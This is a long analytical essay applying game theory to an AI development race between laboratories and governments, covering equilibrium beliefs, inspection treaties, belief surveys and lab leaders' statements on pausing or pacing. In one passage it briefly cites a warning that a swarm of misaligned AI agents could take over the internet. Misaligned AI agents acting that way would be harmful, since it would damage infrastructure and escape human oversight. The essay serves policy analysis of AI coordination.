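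Aumann observes that a person may expect two others to act alike because they went to the same business school, without knowing what the school taught them. Similarly, a third AI company might expect the two leading companies to pause together or race together because their staff trained in the same places, while each leader treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

Laboratories may still be in equilibrium, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger note that players can "blunder" into an equilibrium. But a modeller who assumes equilibrium between laboratories needs some reason other than what the laboratories know about each other today.

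### Learning from experience

One possible reason to keep equilibrium beliefs is that players may learn them from experience. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who play the same game against each other infinitely many times. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the opponents' strategies, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The beliefs can be badly wrong at first. For two players, Kalai and Lehrer require only "a grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns positive probability to the strategy the opponent is actually using. The players then eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

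Suppose a laboratory thinks its rival skips safety tests on 30% of its releases, but allows a 10% chance that the true figure is 80%. If the rival skips the tests on five releases in a row, Bayes' rule raises that 10% to 94%. A laboratory that had ruled out the 80% figure from the start would never come to believe it, whatever its rival did.

A race to superhuman AI may happen only once, and a catastrophe or a decisive victory would end it before rivals could use what they had learned about each other. A defender of equilibrium can rightly answer that the race consists of many smaller contests, such as product releases and safety pledges, which let rivals study each other. But those lessons carry over only if rivals behave the same way when much more is at stake. A company that delays a minor product for extra testing might not delay a system that it expects to decide the race.

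Learning can also fail or take too long. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns the long run, and in some very simple games of incomplete information, players almost never learn to predict each other even roughly. Successful learning does not favour restraint either. Two laboratories that race in every early round will correctly learn to expect racing.

### How policy changes beliefs

Even if today's beliefs are wrong and slow to improve, a new policy may change them. The economist Robert Lucas made a well-known version of this argument in 1976. Forecasters were using estimates of how households and firms had behaved in the past to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas objected that past behaviour depended on what people expected under the old policies, and that a new policy would change those expectations.

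An inspection treaty could make a forecast about an AI race wrong in the same way. Suppose both sides consider catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good, so D = 2, and the danger is again p = 0.2. Each side then does best by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. A survey finds that each side gives its rival only a 10% chance of pausing, which is reasonable given those incentives.

If inspectors have a chance d of catching a side that races alone, early enough for the other to resume racing and make the contest even, the critical trust becomes (1 − d)(1 − p)/(pD). Without inspectors it is 2, which no side can reach. With an 80% chance of detection it falls to 0.4, and racing against a rival that pauses yields −0.24 on average instead of +0.4, which is worse than the 0 from pausing together.

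The surveyed officials reported trust of 0.1 in a rival that stood to gain by racing alone. Under the inspection treaty, the rival no longer gains by doing so, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium for the first time. A modeller who keeps trust at 0.1 will still find both sides racing and conclude that inspections are useless, but that conclusion relies on an answer about a rival with different incentives.

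This is the most practical argument for equilibrium beliefs, but its support for them is limited. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium under the treaty, so the analysis shows only that the treaty could work, not that it will. If inspections raised trust from 0.1 to only 0.3, both sides would still race. Lucas's argument is also an objection to holding beliefs fixed at their old values, not to measuring them. A researcher could ask officials what they would expect a rival to do under inspection, though the officials would be guessing about an arrangement they had never seen.

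### Free beliefs and the common prior

A modeller who can choose any beliefs for the players can explain almost anything after the fact. At D = 9 and p = 0.2, a player pauses if its trust is above 0.44 and races if it is below, so the modeller can fit any of the four possible outcomes by choosing each player's trust. Economists raise the same worry about dropping the common prior. The game theorist Hellman quotes a 2004 warning that differing priors give a modeller enough freedom for "generating virtually any outcome".

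Aumann proved that if all players share a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each chooses the best action given their own information, their behaviour forms a correlated equilibrium, even if they do not know what the others will do. In a correlated equilibrium, players behave as if a lottery with known odds had picked an action for each of them and told each only their own, and no player could gain by choosing a different action.

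In an AI race, private intelligence reports could serve as the lottery. With D = 9 and p = 0.2, suppose both sides pause with probability 0.5, both race with probability 0.3, and each races alone with probability 0.1. A side whose information leads it to pause has a trust of 0.83, and one whose information leads it to race has a trust of 0.25. Neither value is possible in a Nash equilibrium of this game, and one side sometimes pauses while the other races. But trust is right on average, since each side pauses with probability 0.6 and average trust is also 0.6.

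Without a common prior, beliefs need not be right even on average. Aumann describes a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Careful reasoning leads to a pair of actions in which one player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the players' priors differ, however, both can choose riskier actions because each thinks their own chance of winning 9 is twice their chance of losing 9. Each then expects to gain 3, although their gains must add up to zero.

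Aumann, like Morris in 1995, asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities. He answers that no taste is unbiased, but people do try to make unbiased estimates, and they consult experts on probabilities. In his view, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also calls correlated equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of treating all uncertainty as a matter of probability.

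Faruk Gul disputed this in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. He argues that if Aumann's model only describes players' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, then the earlier stage at which they held the prior is meaningless, and so is the assumption that they shared it. If that stage did happen, the approach is no longer Bayesian, and it is still unclear why everyone should have held the same prior. The objection fits an AI race well, because American and Chinese officials never had both the same information and the same estimates of the danger.

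Other theorists have tried to defend the common prior assumption. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, look for versions of it that make sense without an earlier stage. Hedoin proposes an account based on symmetric reasoning, in which people expect others to reason from shared evidence as they do.

Public disagreement is a more direct problem for the common prior assumption. Sensible people often hear each other out in public and still disagree, which the theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to rule out if they share a prior. Morris considers this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption. Two laboratory heads who repeatedly state different risk estimates for the same stage seem to be an example. A defender could reply that neither is sure the other is being candid, so their true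 estimates are not common knowledge, but this reply makes the assumption very hard to test.

The worry about free beliefs is also much weaker when the beliefs come from a survey, because a researcher who records trust before the sides act can't adjust it afterwards to fit what they did. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues more generally that dropping the common prior does not mean "anything can happen". With surveys, though, a small error near the critical trust can reverse the prediction.

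A modeller can also drop the common prior and keep equilibrium, as in the earlier example of two sides that disagree sharply about the danger. Gul's criticism and the evidence of public disagreement are reasons to let estimates of the danger differ, but they don't show that the sides have wrong expectations about each other's conduct.

### Agreements that would last

Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, defends equilibrium as a way to judge institutions, even if it describes people imperfectly. If a modeller assumes that people misunderstand their situation and finds that an institution works badly, the fault might lie with the people rather than the institution. Assuming that everyone understands the situation and pursues their own interests removes this ambiguity. If a predicted outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one person could do better by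 learning more about where their interests lie.

A treaty that is not an equilibrium therefore depends on somebody's mistake. In the inspection treaty with D = 2 and p = 0.2, suppose both governments believe the inspectors would catch a lone racer 80% of the time when the real figure is 30%. Both may pause for years. But racing alone would yield +0.16 on average, so the first government to discover how weak the inspections are has a reason to break the treaty. A survey of the two governments would show high trust and would not reveal the problem.

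Myerson does not claim that equilibrium should be the only basis for studying institutions, and there is good reason to go beyond it when studying AI races. People can correct a misunderstanding about an ordinary institution after it has caused some harm, but in a race that could end in catastrophe, they may have to correct it beforehand. In that case, a treaty must work given the beliefs governments actually hold when it begins.

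Equilibrium analysis is little help in determining how strong such a treaty must be. With D = 2 and p = 0.2, mutual restraint is an equilibrium at any detection rate above 50%. But each side should pause only if its trust is at least 0.9 when the detection rate is 55%, 0.4 when it is 80%, and 0.1 when it is 95%. Two governments that start with a trust of 0.2 would keep racing under the first two treaties and pause under the third.

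## The case for using measured beliefs

The strength an inspection treaty needs depends on how much the two governments trust each other at the start. In a stag hunt, a modeller can't derive that trust from the governments' payoffs, so advocates of measured beliefs conclude that researchers have to ask about it directly.

### One probability instead of an equilibrium

Kadane and Larkey argue in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that a player who has a probability for each action the opponent might take doesn't need to solve the game and can just pick the action with the highest expected payoff. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that in a game played once, the player's opinions about anything other than the opponent's behavior are irrelevant and can be averaged out.

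In the race with D = 9 and p = 0.2, suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be cautious, with a 90% chance of pausing, or bold, with a 30% chance. A's trust is the average, 0.6. Pausing then yields −1.04 and racing −1.32, so A should pause. A would make the same choice if its 0.6 came from a spy's report or a hunch.

The encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who treats other people's acts as facts about an uncertain world, like the weather. Other people's payoffs matter only as evidence of what they will do. This view partly answers Harsanyi's complaint about discarded information, since A can use B's rationality as evidence when deciding how much to trust B.

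Kadane and Larkey also distinguish advising a player from predicting a game. An adviser to A needs only A's beliefs and payoffs, but a forecaster of the race also needs B's, and the two players' beliefs may be inconsistent with each other. They add that whether a game is played once or repeatedly matters more on their view than in conventional theory. In a repeated race, A has to consider how B would react to each of A's moves, so a single number for trust is not enough.

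### Why conduct does not reveal beliefs

A forecaster often cannot work out what a laboratory believes by watching what it does. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) shows why, using the ultimatum game. In this game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

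Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three are selfish and want as much money as possible, and three are fair-minded and care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the types differ in how likely they think the other person is to accept a low offer. With $12 to divide, the selfish types offer $3, $6 and $6, and the fair-minded types offer $6, $6 and $8. Two types from each group offer exactly half, so an experimenter who sees a $6 offer can't tell a fair-minded proposer from a selfish one who fears rejection.

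A laboratory that races is just as hard to read. Each of the three laboratories below would race, for a different reason.

| Why it races | D | p | Trust | Critical trust | Smallest single change that would make it pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the danger is small | 9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | Out of reach | p rises to about 0.12 |
| It minds catastrophe less, relative to winning | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Out of reach | D rises to 5 |
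| It distrusts its rival | 9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 | Trust rises to 0.44 |

The first two laboratories have payoffs ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the third is in a stag hunt. Reassurance that the rival would not race would change only the third laboratory's choice. Safety research that revealed a larger danger could change the first laboratory's choice. The second would change its choice only if its payoffs changed, for example if the prize for winning were smaller or inspections were quick enough to cancel the gain from racing alone.

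Researchers who have data only on choices usually assume that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible. Many models in labour economics, for instance, assume that teenagers know how much schooling raises earnings, although labour economists themselves disagree about it. He also showed that a false assumption about expectations can distort conclusions about what people want. If students ignore their own ability when predicting their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

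The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose a modeller assumes that the first laboratory in the table puts the danger at 0.2, when it puts it at 0.05. The laboratory races with a trust of 0.8, so the modeller infers that D is below 5, although it is 9. The modeller would wrongly conclude that the laboratory doesn't much mind catastrophe, when it fears catastrophe but doubts it will happen.

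Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about which game best describes arms competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978 as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, because war, loss of control and the concentration of power would make racing so dangerous. It adds that verification suits a stag hunt because it builds confidence without changing the payoffs, and that no realistic commitment could change them when a state's survival is at stake.

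Two examples in *The Manhattan Trap* imply very different values of critical trust. In the first, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If racing alone yields 2 and pausing alone yields 0, as the paper's definition of the game requires, a state should pause when its trust is above one in nine. In the second, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds even though its trust is 0.8, and would hold back only if its trust were above 0.9.

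Which example is closer to the truth depends on what officials believe. A good argument that the danger is large doesn't show that officials accept it.

### From answers to a forecast

A researcher who can put questions to both sides of the simple race needs three answers from each. The critical risk is easier to ask about than D, because few people could give a number for D.

1. Ask for the critical risk, p*. "If you were certain your rival would pause, what is the highest chance of catastrophe at which you would still go ahead?" An answer of 10% implies D = 9.
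2. Ask for the catastrophe probability, p, if the technology is built under race conditions. If the respondent thinks two racers are more dangerous than one, the researcher needs both figures and the longer calculation that goes with them.
3. Ask for trust, q, as the chance that the rival will pause by a stated date.
4. Calculate the critical trust. With a single p, it equals the odds of p* divided by the odds of p, where the odds of a probability are x/(1 − x). For p* = 0.1 and p = 0.2, this is 1/9 divided by 1/4, or 0.44. The side should pause if its trust is at least that high.
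5. Combine the two best responses into a forecast, then work out how a policy would change the answers and repeat the calculation.

Suppose both sides report a critical risk of 0.1. A puts the danger at 0.15 and its trust in B at 0.5, while B puts the danger at 0.3 and its trust in A at 0.4. A races because its trust is below its critical trust of 0.63, while B pauses because its trust is above its critical trust of 0.26.

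An equilibrium analysis of the same two sides finds that both might pause or both might race. The survey shows that B is ready to pause but A is not, because A's trust in B is 13 points too low. A is wrong about B, and if a mediator privately convinced A that B is ready to pause, A would pause too. Telling only B about A's plans would make B race. If both sides read the forecast and each assumed the other would act as predicted, A would pause and B would race, the reverse of what was forecast. The forecast therefore holds for the first move, before either side learns what the other intends.

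A modeller can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how a policy would change A's trust. Suppose inspectors visit B before A decides. If B has stopped, they report this 90% of the time, and if B is secretly racing, they wrongly report that it has stopped 20% of the time. A favourable report raises A's trust from 0.5 to 0.82, which is enough for A to stop. If A had started at 0.1, the same report would raise its trust only to 0.33, and A would still race. How accurate the inspectors need to be therefore depends on A's initial trust.

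Manski criticises survey questions that ask whether an event is "very likely" or "fairly likely", because people understand these phrases differently. Percentages give everyone the same scale. Manski and others found that people answer percentage questions as willingly as verbal ones and use the whole scale, although sceptics had predicted that they would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster found that the probabilities consumers gave for buying a car or an appliance predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers about whether they intended to buy.

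Most of that evidence comes from people asked about their own jobs, incomes and purchases, which they know far better than a rival government's plans. People also tend to round their answers to the nearest 5%, which can matter a great deal in a race. With D = 9, changing an answer from 10% to 15% lowers the critical trust from 1 to 0.63.

Manski suggests asking people for a range when they don't have a precise figure in mind. If a side with D = 9 puts the danger between 0.15 and 0.25, its critical trust lies between 0.33 and 0.63, so we can't forecast whether it will pause if it reports its trust as "40 to 60%". If it instead puts the danger between 0.3 and 0.4, its critical trust is at most 0.26, so it should pause at any level of trust from 40 to 60%.

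### Options between equilibrium and free beliefs

A modeller who doubts that players predict each other correctly can still keep parts of equilibrium theory. The smallest change is to let the two sides disagree about the facts while still predicting each other's conduct correctly. In such an equilibrium with differing priors, A might put the danger at 0.5 and B at 0.05, and both race. The modeller then has to survey beliefs about the danger (p) but not beliefs about the other side's conduct (q). Theorists have proposed methods for solving such games with private information, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) observes that these methods "have not caught on".

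**Self-confirming equilibrium** allows players to be wrong about each other's conduct in some ways. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) require players' beliefs to be correct about what happens when everyone follows their strategy, but not about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose A moves first in the race with D = 9 and p = 0.2, and B sees A's move before replying. B would answer a pause with a pause, and both would get 0, but A thinks there is only a 20% chance that B would pause. A therefore values pausing at −2.08 and racing at −1.8, so A races and B races in reply.

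A never tries pausing, so it never sees anything that contradicts its belief, however many times the game is repeated. If A put the chance of B following at 31% or more, it would pause and discover its mistake. A survey of B could reveal the mistake without the risk of pausing. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use what they know of their opponents' payoffs to judge how those opponents would respond. If A knew B's payoffs and that B was rational, it would expect B to follow.

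*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) argues that false beliefs about untried actions also underlie Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. An official's belief about how a rival would behave under an untried treaty is also a belief about an untried action, so years of experience may have done nothing to correct it.

**Rationalizability** does not require beliefs about conduct to be correct, even about conduct that players observe. The tutorial *Rationalizability and iterated dominance* describes the procedure, which Bernheim and Pearce proposed independently in 1984. The modeller deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief, then repeats the step, allowing only beliefs about the actions that remain, until no more can be deleted. If B puts the danger at 0.05, the first round deletes pausing for B. The second round deletes pausing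 for A, even if A puts the danger at 0.5, because A's best response to a racing rival is to race. In a stag hunt both actions survive, so the modeller cannot forecast which one players will choose without data on trust.

**Level-k models** replace correct expectations with a limited number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player responds best to level 0, and a level-2 player responds best to level 1. If level 0 tosses a coin between racing and pausing, a level-1 side has a trust of 0.5. With D = 9 and p = 0.2, it needs a trust of 0.44 to pause, so it pauses, and so does every level above it. At p = 0.15 it needs 0.63, so every level above 0 races. The switch comes at about p = 0.18. The model gives one forecast where equilibrium gives two, but the forecast depends on what level 0 is assumed to do, and if level 0 always races, every higher level races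 too.

In a cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels of strategic reasoning. *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (Aguirregabiria and Jeon, 2018) reviews an application by Goldfarb and Yang to American internet providers choosing new modems in 1997. The managers' average level was 2.67, at the high end of laboratory results. The model fitted the data no better than an equilibrium model did, but it implied that differences in strategic skill had slowed the spread of the new technology.

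Adversarial risk analysis is a way to advise one side rather than solve the game for all players. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) list what that side needs: probabilities for the opponent's actions, probabilities for the outcomes of each pair of actions, and its own payoffs. The probabilities for the opponent's actions are the hardest to get. To estimate them, an analyst works through the opponent's decision many times, each time drawing the opponent's payoffs and beliefs at random from the range considered possible, and counts how often each action is best for the opponent.

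A can do this by hand for a small case. Suppose A knows that B has D = 9, but thinks B's estimate of the danger is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.3. A also thinks B's trust in A is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, whatever B's estimate of the danger. B would pause in three of the nine combinations, which are a danger of 0.15 with a trust of 0.8, and a danger of 0.3 with a trust of either 0.5 or 0.8. A's trust in B should therefore be one third. With that trust, A should race if it puts the danger at 0.2 and pause if it puts the danger at 0.3.

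This is close to what Kadane and Larkey wanted, and it adds a method for finding the probability. The method also allows for doubt about whether an opponent seeks an equilibrium, reasons a few steps ahead or follows a habit. But A has to guess B's trust in A, which depends on how B models A, and so on. Banks and colleagues stop after a few steps, citing evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. They concede that none of their objections to game theory is decisive and that their own methods take considerable effort.

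### Firms that misjudged their rivals

Economists have already tested whether companies hold equilibrium beliefs, mostly by inferring their expectations from their conduct. Aguirregabiria and Jeon describe one of the clearest cases, a study by Aguirregabiria and Magesan of how McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in Britain from 1991 to 1995. McDonald's took account of how many restaurants Burger King already had in a district, but Burger King hardly reacted to the number of McDonald's restaurants, which is odd for a company competing for the same customers.

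To test whether wrong expectations were the cause, Aguirregabiria and Magesan needed variables that affected one company's costs without directly affecting the other's profits. They used the number of restaurants each company already had in a district and the distance to its nearest restaurant elsewhere. If the distance to another McDonald's affects Burger King's decision, Burger King must expect that distance to affect what McDonald's does. The researchers could then compare the expected effect with the real one. This gets around Manski's problem only if the assumption about costs and profits is right.

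They rejected the hypothesis that Burger King's beliefs were unbiased, but could not reject it for McDonald's. Burger King mostly underestimated the chance that McDonald's would open a second restaurant where it already had one. Correct beliefs would have raised Burger King's profits by almost 3% in 1991, but by 1995 the gain would have been practically zero.

Both sides can use this result. Burger King's beliefs were wrong, and a model that assumed they were right gave less plausible estimates of how strongly the companies competed. But the cost of the error was modest and had vanished within four years, as defenders of equilibrium would expect. Burger King could watch its rival open restaurants in district after district, while an AI laboratory has far fewer chances to observe a rival deciding whether to stop.

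Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, finds that biased beliefs are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. Such mistakes may therefore be more likely in an AI race, which is new, and after a treaty to limit it, which would be a large change in the rules.

Mistakes can also do more harm than bad incentives. Hortaçsu and Puller used data on firms' costs in the Texas electricity market to calculate what each firm should have bid. Aguirregabiria and Jeon report that large firms came close to the best bids but small firms did not. The small firms' errors caused more inefficiency than the large firms' market power. A later study estimated that raising the least sophisticated firms to the middle level would make the market 9% to 16% more efficient. Hortaçsu and Puller attributed the small firms' errors to weak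 bidding departments, so the errors may have come from poor calculation as well as from wrong beliefs about rivals.

### Problems with asking

Economists long avoided survey answers about expectations because they held that people's actions are more credible than their statements. Manski looked for the scientific basis of this rule and found little, mainly criticism of interviews with businessmen in the 1940s and poor results from vaguely worded consumer surveys in the 1950s and 1960s. However, the key people in an AI race have unusually strong reasons to mislead.

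In the simple race, each side is better off if the other pauses, whether or not it plans to pause itself. A side that intends to race can therefore gain by promising to pause, so the rival learns little from such a promise. Executives who want lighter regulation may also exaggerate a rival's determination, as may officials who want a bigger budget. Confidential surveys weaken these motives but don't remove them if respondents fear a leak.

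Experimenters encourage honesty with scoring rules, which pay people according to how well their stated probabilities match events. One such rule pays 1 − (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 0.2 expects to earn 0.84 by reporting 0.2 and 0.80 by reporting 0, so a person who only wants the highest average payment has a reason to report honestly.

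The rule stops rewarding honesty when the event is a catastrophe that nobody would survive to be paid for. The same person now expects 0.77 from an honest answer and 0.80 from reporting zero. Zero is the best report for anyone, however frightened, so the reward encourages people to deny the danger. A survivable catastrophe that is decades away causes a milder version of the problem, because a payment that far off is worth little today.

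Scoring rules work better for measuring trust in a rival, because a researcher can check whether the rival delays a product or publishes a safety test within a year. Those questions are still narrower than whether the rival would give up a decisive lead. The payment would also have to exceed what a company might lose by revealing its expectations, and Aguirregabiria and Jeon warn that this could be extremely expensive. In 2018 they knew of no study that had used scoring rules to elicit firms' beliefs.

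Vaguely defined events cause problems even when respondents answer honestly. One official may count a six-month delay as a pause, while another has in mind a verified halt to all large training runs. "Catastrophe" could mean a deadly cyberattack or human extinction, and each meaning needs its own p and D. If A answers about one and B about the other, the researcher may mistake the difference in meaning for a disagreement about the facts.

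Even a clear, honest answer covers only part of what a model needs. Aguirregabiria and Jeon point out that data on beliefs rarely show what a firm would expect in every situation it might face, or how its expectations change over time. An executive who gives a rival a 30% chance of pausing today might say 5% after losing the lead, or 60% after a serious accident. A researcher forecasting the race beyond its first move has to ask about those situations too.

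## What lab leaders and staff say, and how their companies act

No head of an AI company has published all three numbers needed to forecast the race: a catastrophe probability, a critical risk and a level of trust in rivals. A few have given a catastrophe probability. Several have made statements that bear on their critical risk, usually that they would slow down if the others did. They have said a lot about their trust in rivals but given hardly any numbers for it.

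### Odds of disaster

Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told an investment conference in October 2024 that the chance of AI going bad was perhaps 10% to 20%. These figures don't quite match the p of a race model, because neither man said which outcomes he was counting or whether his figure assumes that companies keep racing. The bad outcomes could be anything from a lasting dictatorship to human extinction.

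Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), has been more precise. In a September 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate has a defined event and period but no upper limit.

Other leaders have described the risk without putting a number on it. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis said on a podcast in July 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible, but declined to give a figure because it would suggest precision that nobody has. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2026 that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.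 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. On the same day, Meta's chief scientist signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI. A modeller who treats Meta as one player with one p has to decide whose p to use.

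Leaders of Chinese AI labs have talked more about reaching advanced AI than about whether humanity would survive it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the real goal. Neither man estimated the danger in these remarks.

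By November 2026, Amodei was objecting to the question of how likely disaster is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers build, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is close to the setup of *Racing to the Precipice*, where the danger depends on the winner's precautions. It also makes his earlier 25% estimate hard to use, because someone who put the danger at 5% in a careful race and 45% in a careless one, and thought each equally likely, would also report 25%. With D = 9, that person should race in the careful case whatever the rival does, but should pause in the careless case even with very little trust in the rival. Surveyors would do better to ask for both figures.

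### When they expect it

Leaders are more willing to share their timelines, which are also beliefs about the facts. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, while Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in an essay published that month that powerful AI could be two years away.

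Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives three scenarios for AI that helps to build its successors. In the first, progress stalls, which the company says it doesn't consider likely. It reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, and that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. By September, Amodei's worry had become more specific, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

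These dates refer to different things, so the gaps between them overstate the disagreement. Even so, gaps of this size can matter in a model. A leader who gives even odds of AGI within two years in effect expects a 29% chance each year, while one who gives even odds within five years expects 13%. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' repeated race, mutual restraint was an equilibrium only when the chance per round was below one in six. If a round lasts a year, only the second leader would think restraint could last.

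### Pausing if everyone else does

At Davos, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei, also at Davos, said he too would prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He was confident that he and Hassabis could settle the matter themselves if the adversaries were out of the race.

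Remarks like these are better evidence about the type of game than any estimate of p. In the two-sided race, a side that would pause if its rival did is above its critical risk, so its payoffs are those of a stag hunt. A leader who would pause on those terms and estimated the danger at 25% would have to consider a catastrophe more than three times as bad as winning is good.

Journalists often describe the situation differently. Axios called it "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks losing. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. The two games differ only in what a company would do if it were sure the others would slow down, and Hassabis answered that question.

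Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Its conditions were that well-resourced laboratories in more than one country stop on the same terms, that each be able to check that the others had stopped, and that the agreement settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

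The sentence has so many conditions that it reveals little about trust. A company that needs a trust of 0.9 before it should pause could sincerely promise to pause once it had proof that everyone else had paused, and so could a company that needs only 0.1.

Verification can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the inspection treaty with D = 2 did. A company could therefore make Anthropic's promise sincerely even if its payoffs today are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of a stag hunt, because the only condition put to him was that everyone else paused, though he may have been imagining a verifiable pause.

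Anthropic also gave two reasons for not stopping alone. It said that a unilateral pause would change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The first reason fits any of the race models. The second is a belief about who would build AI more carefully, and it resembles the Saviour's Trap in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where each side hurries because it considers itself the safer one. Felstead similarly suggests that each laboratory might keep going because it believes it is more careful than its competitors.

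Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy amounts to building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Yet he says in the same essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the Saviour's Trap applied to countries.

### From pausing to pacing

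The September essay divides a slowdown into three steps according to who has to agree. The first is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to on its own. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is for governments to coordinate globally. Only the second and third steps would slow development directly, and both require other companies or governments to agree.

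The first step could still raise rivals' trust in Anthropic, because evaluators inside the company can show them that it is keeping its commitments. Those evaluators tell Anthropic nothing about its rivals, so Anthropic's trust in its rivals should rise only if they let evaluators in too.

Other leaders responded warmly within days. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile account, adds Hassabis to those who agreed. The four leaders' endorsements are not strong evidence of a stag hunt, because they gave up nothing by endorsing the idea, and even a company that intends to race gains if its rivals slow down.

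In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a claim about how rivals would act, while "undesirable" is about payoffs. Amodei expects AI to bring cures for diseases and faster growth that everyone would share. The simple race leaves out such shared benefits, because it gives both sides 0 if nobody builds AI and treats one side's win as the other's loss. Suppose safe AI is worth an extra 0.5 to each side, whoever builds it. With D = 9 and p = 0.05, each side gets an average of +0.025 from racing together, slightly better than the 0 from a joint pause, so neither would have a reason to want a pause. At p = 0.2, each gets −1.4 from racing, and a joint pause is much better.

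A leader with these views can reject a full stop and still want everyone to slow down, as Amodei does. His proposal matches Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which firms advance together as fast as safety research allows. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A survey that offered only "race" or "pause" as answers would misrepresent his position.

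Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, this is a promise Anthropic would lose little by keeping in the simple model, because if safe AI is impossible then p is 1 and racing gains a side nothing. A promise to stop alone at, say, p = 0.5 would be far more informative. It would conflict with the basic model, where racing is always the better reply to a racing rival, and suggest that Anthropic believes two racers are more dangerous than one.

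### The staff letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that automates AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

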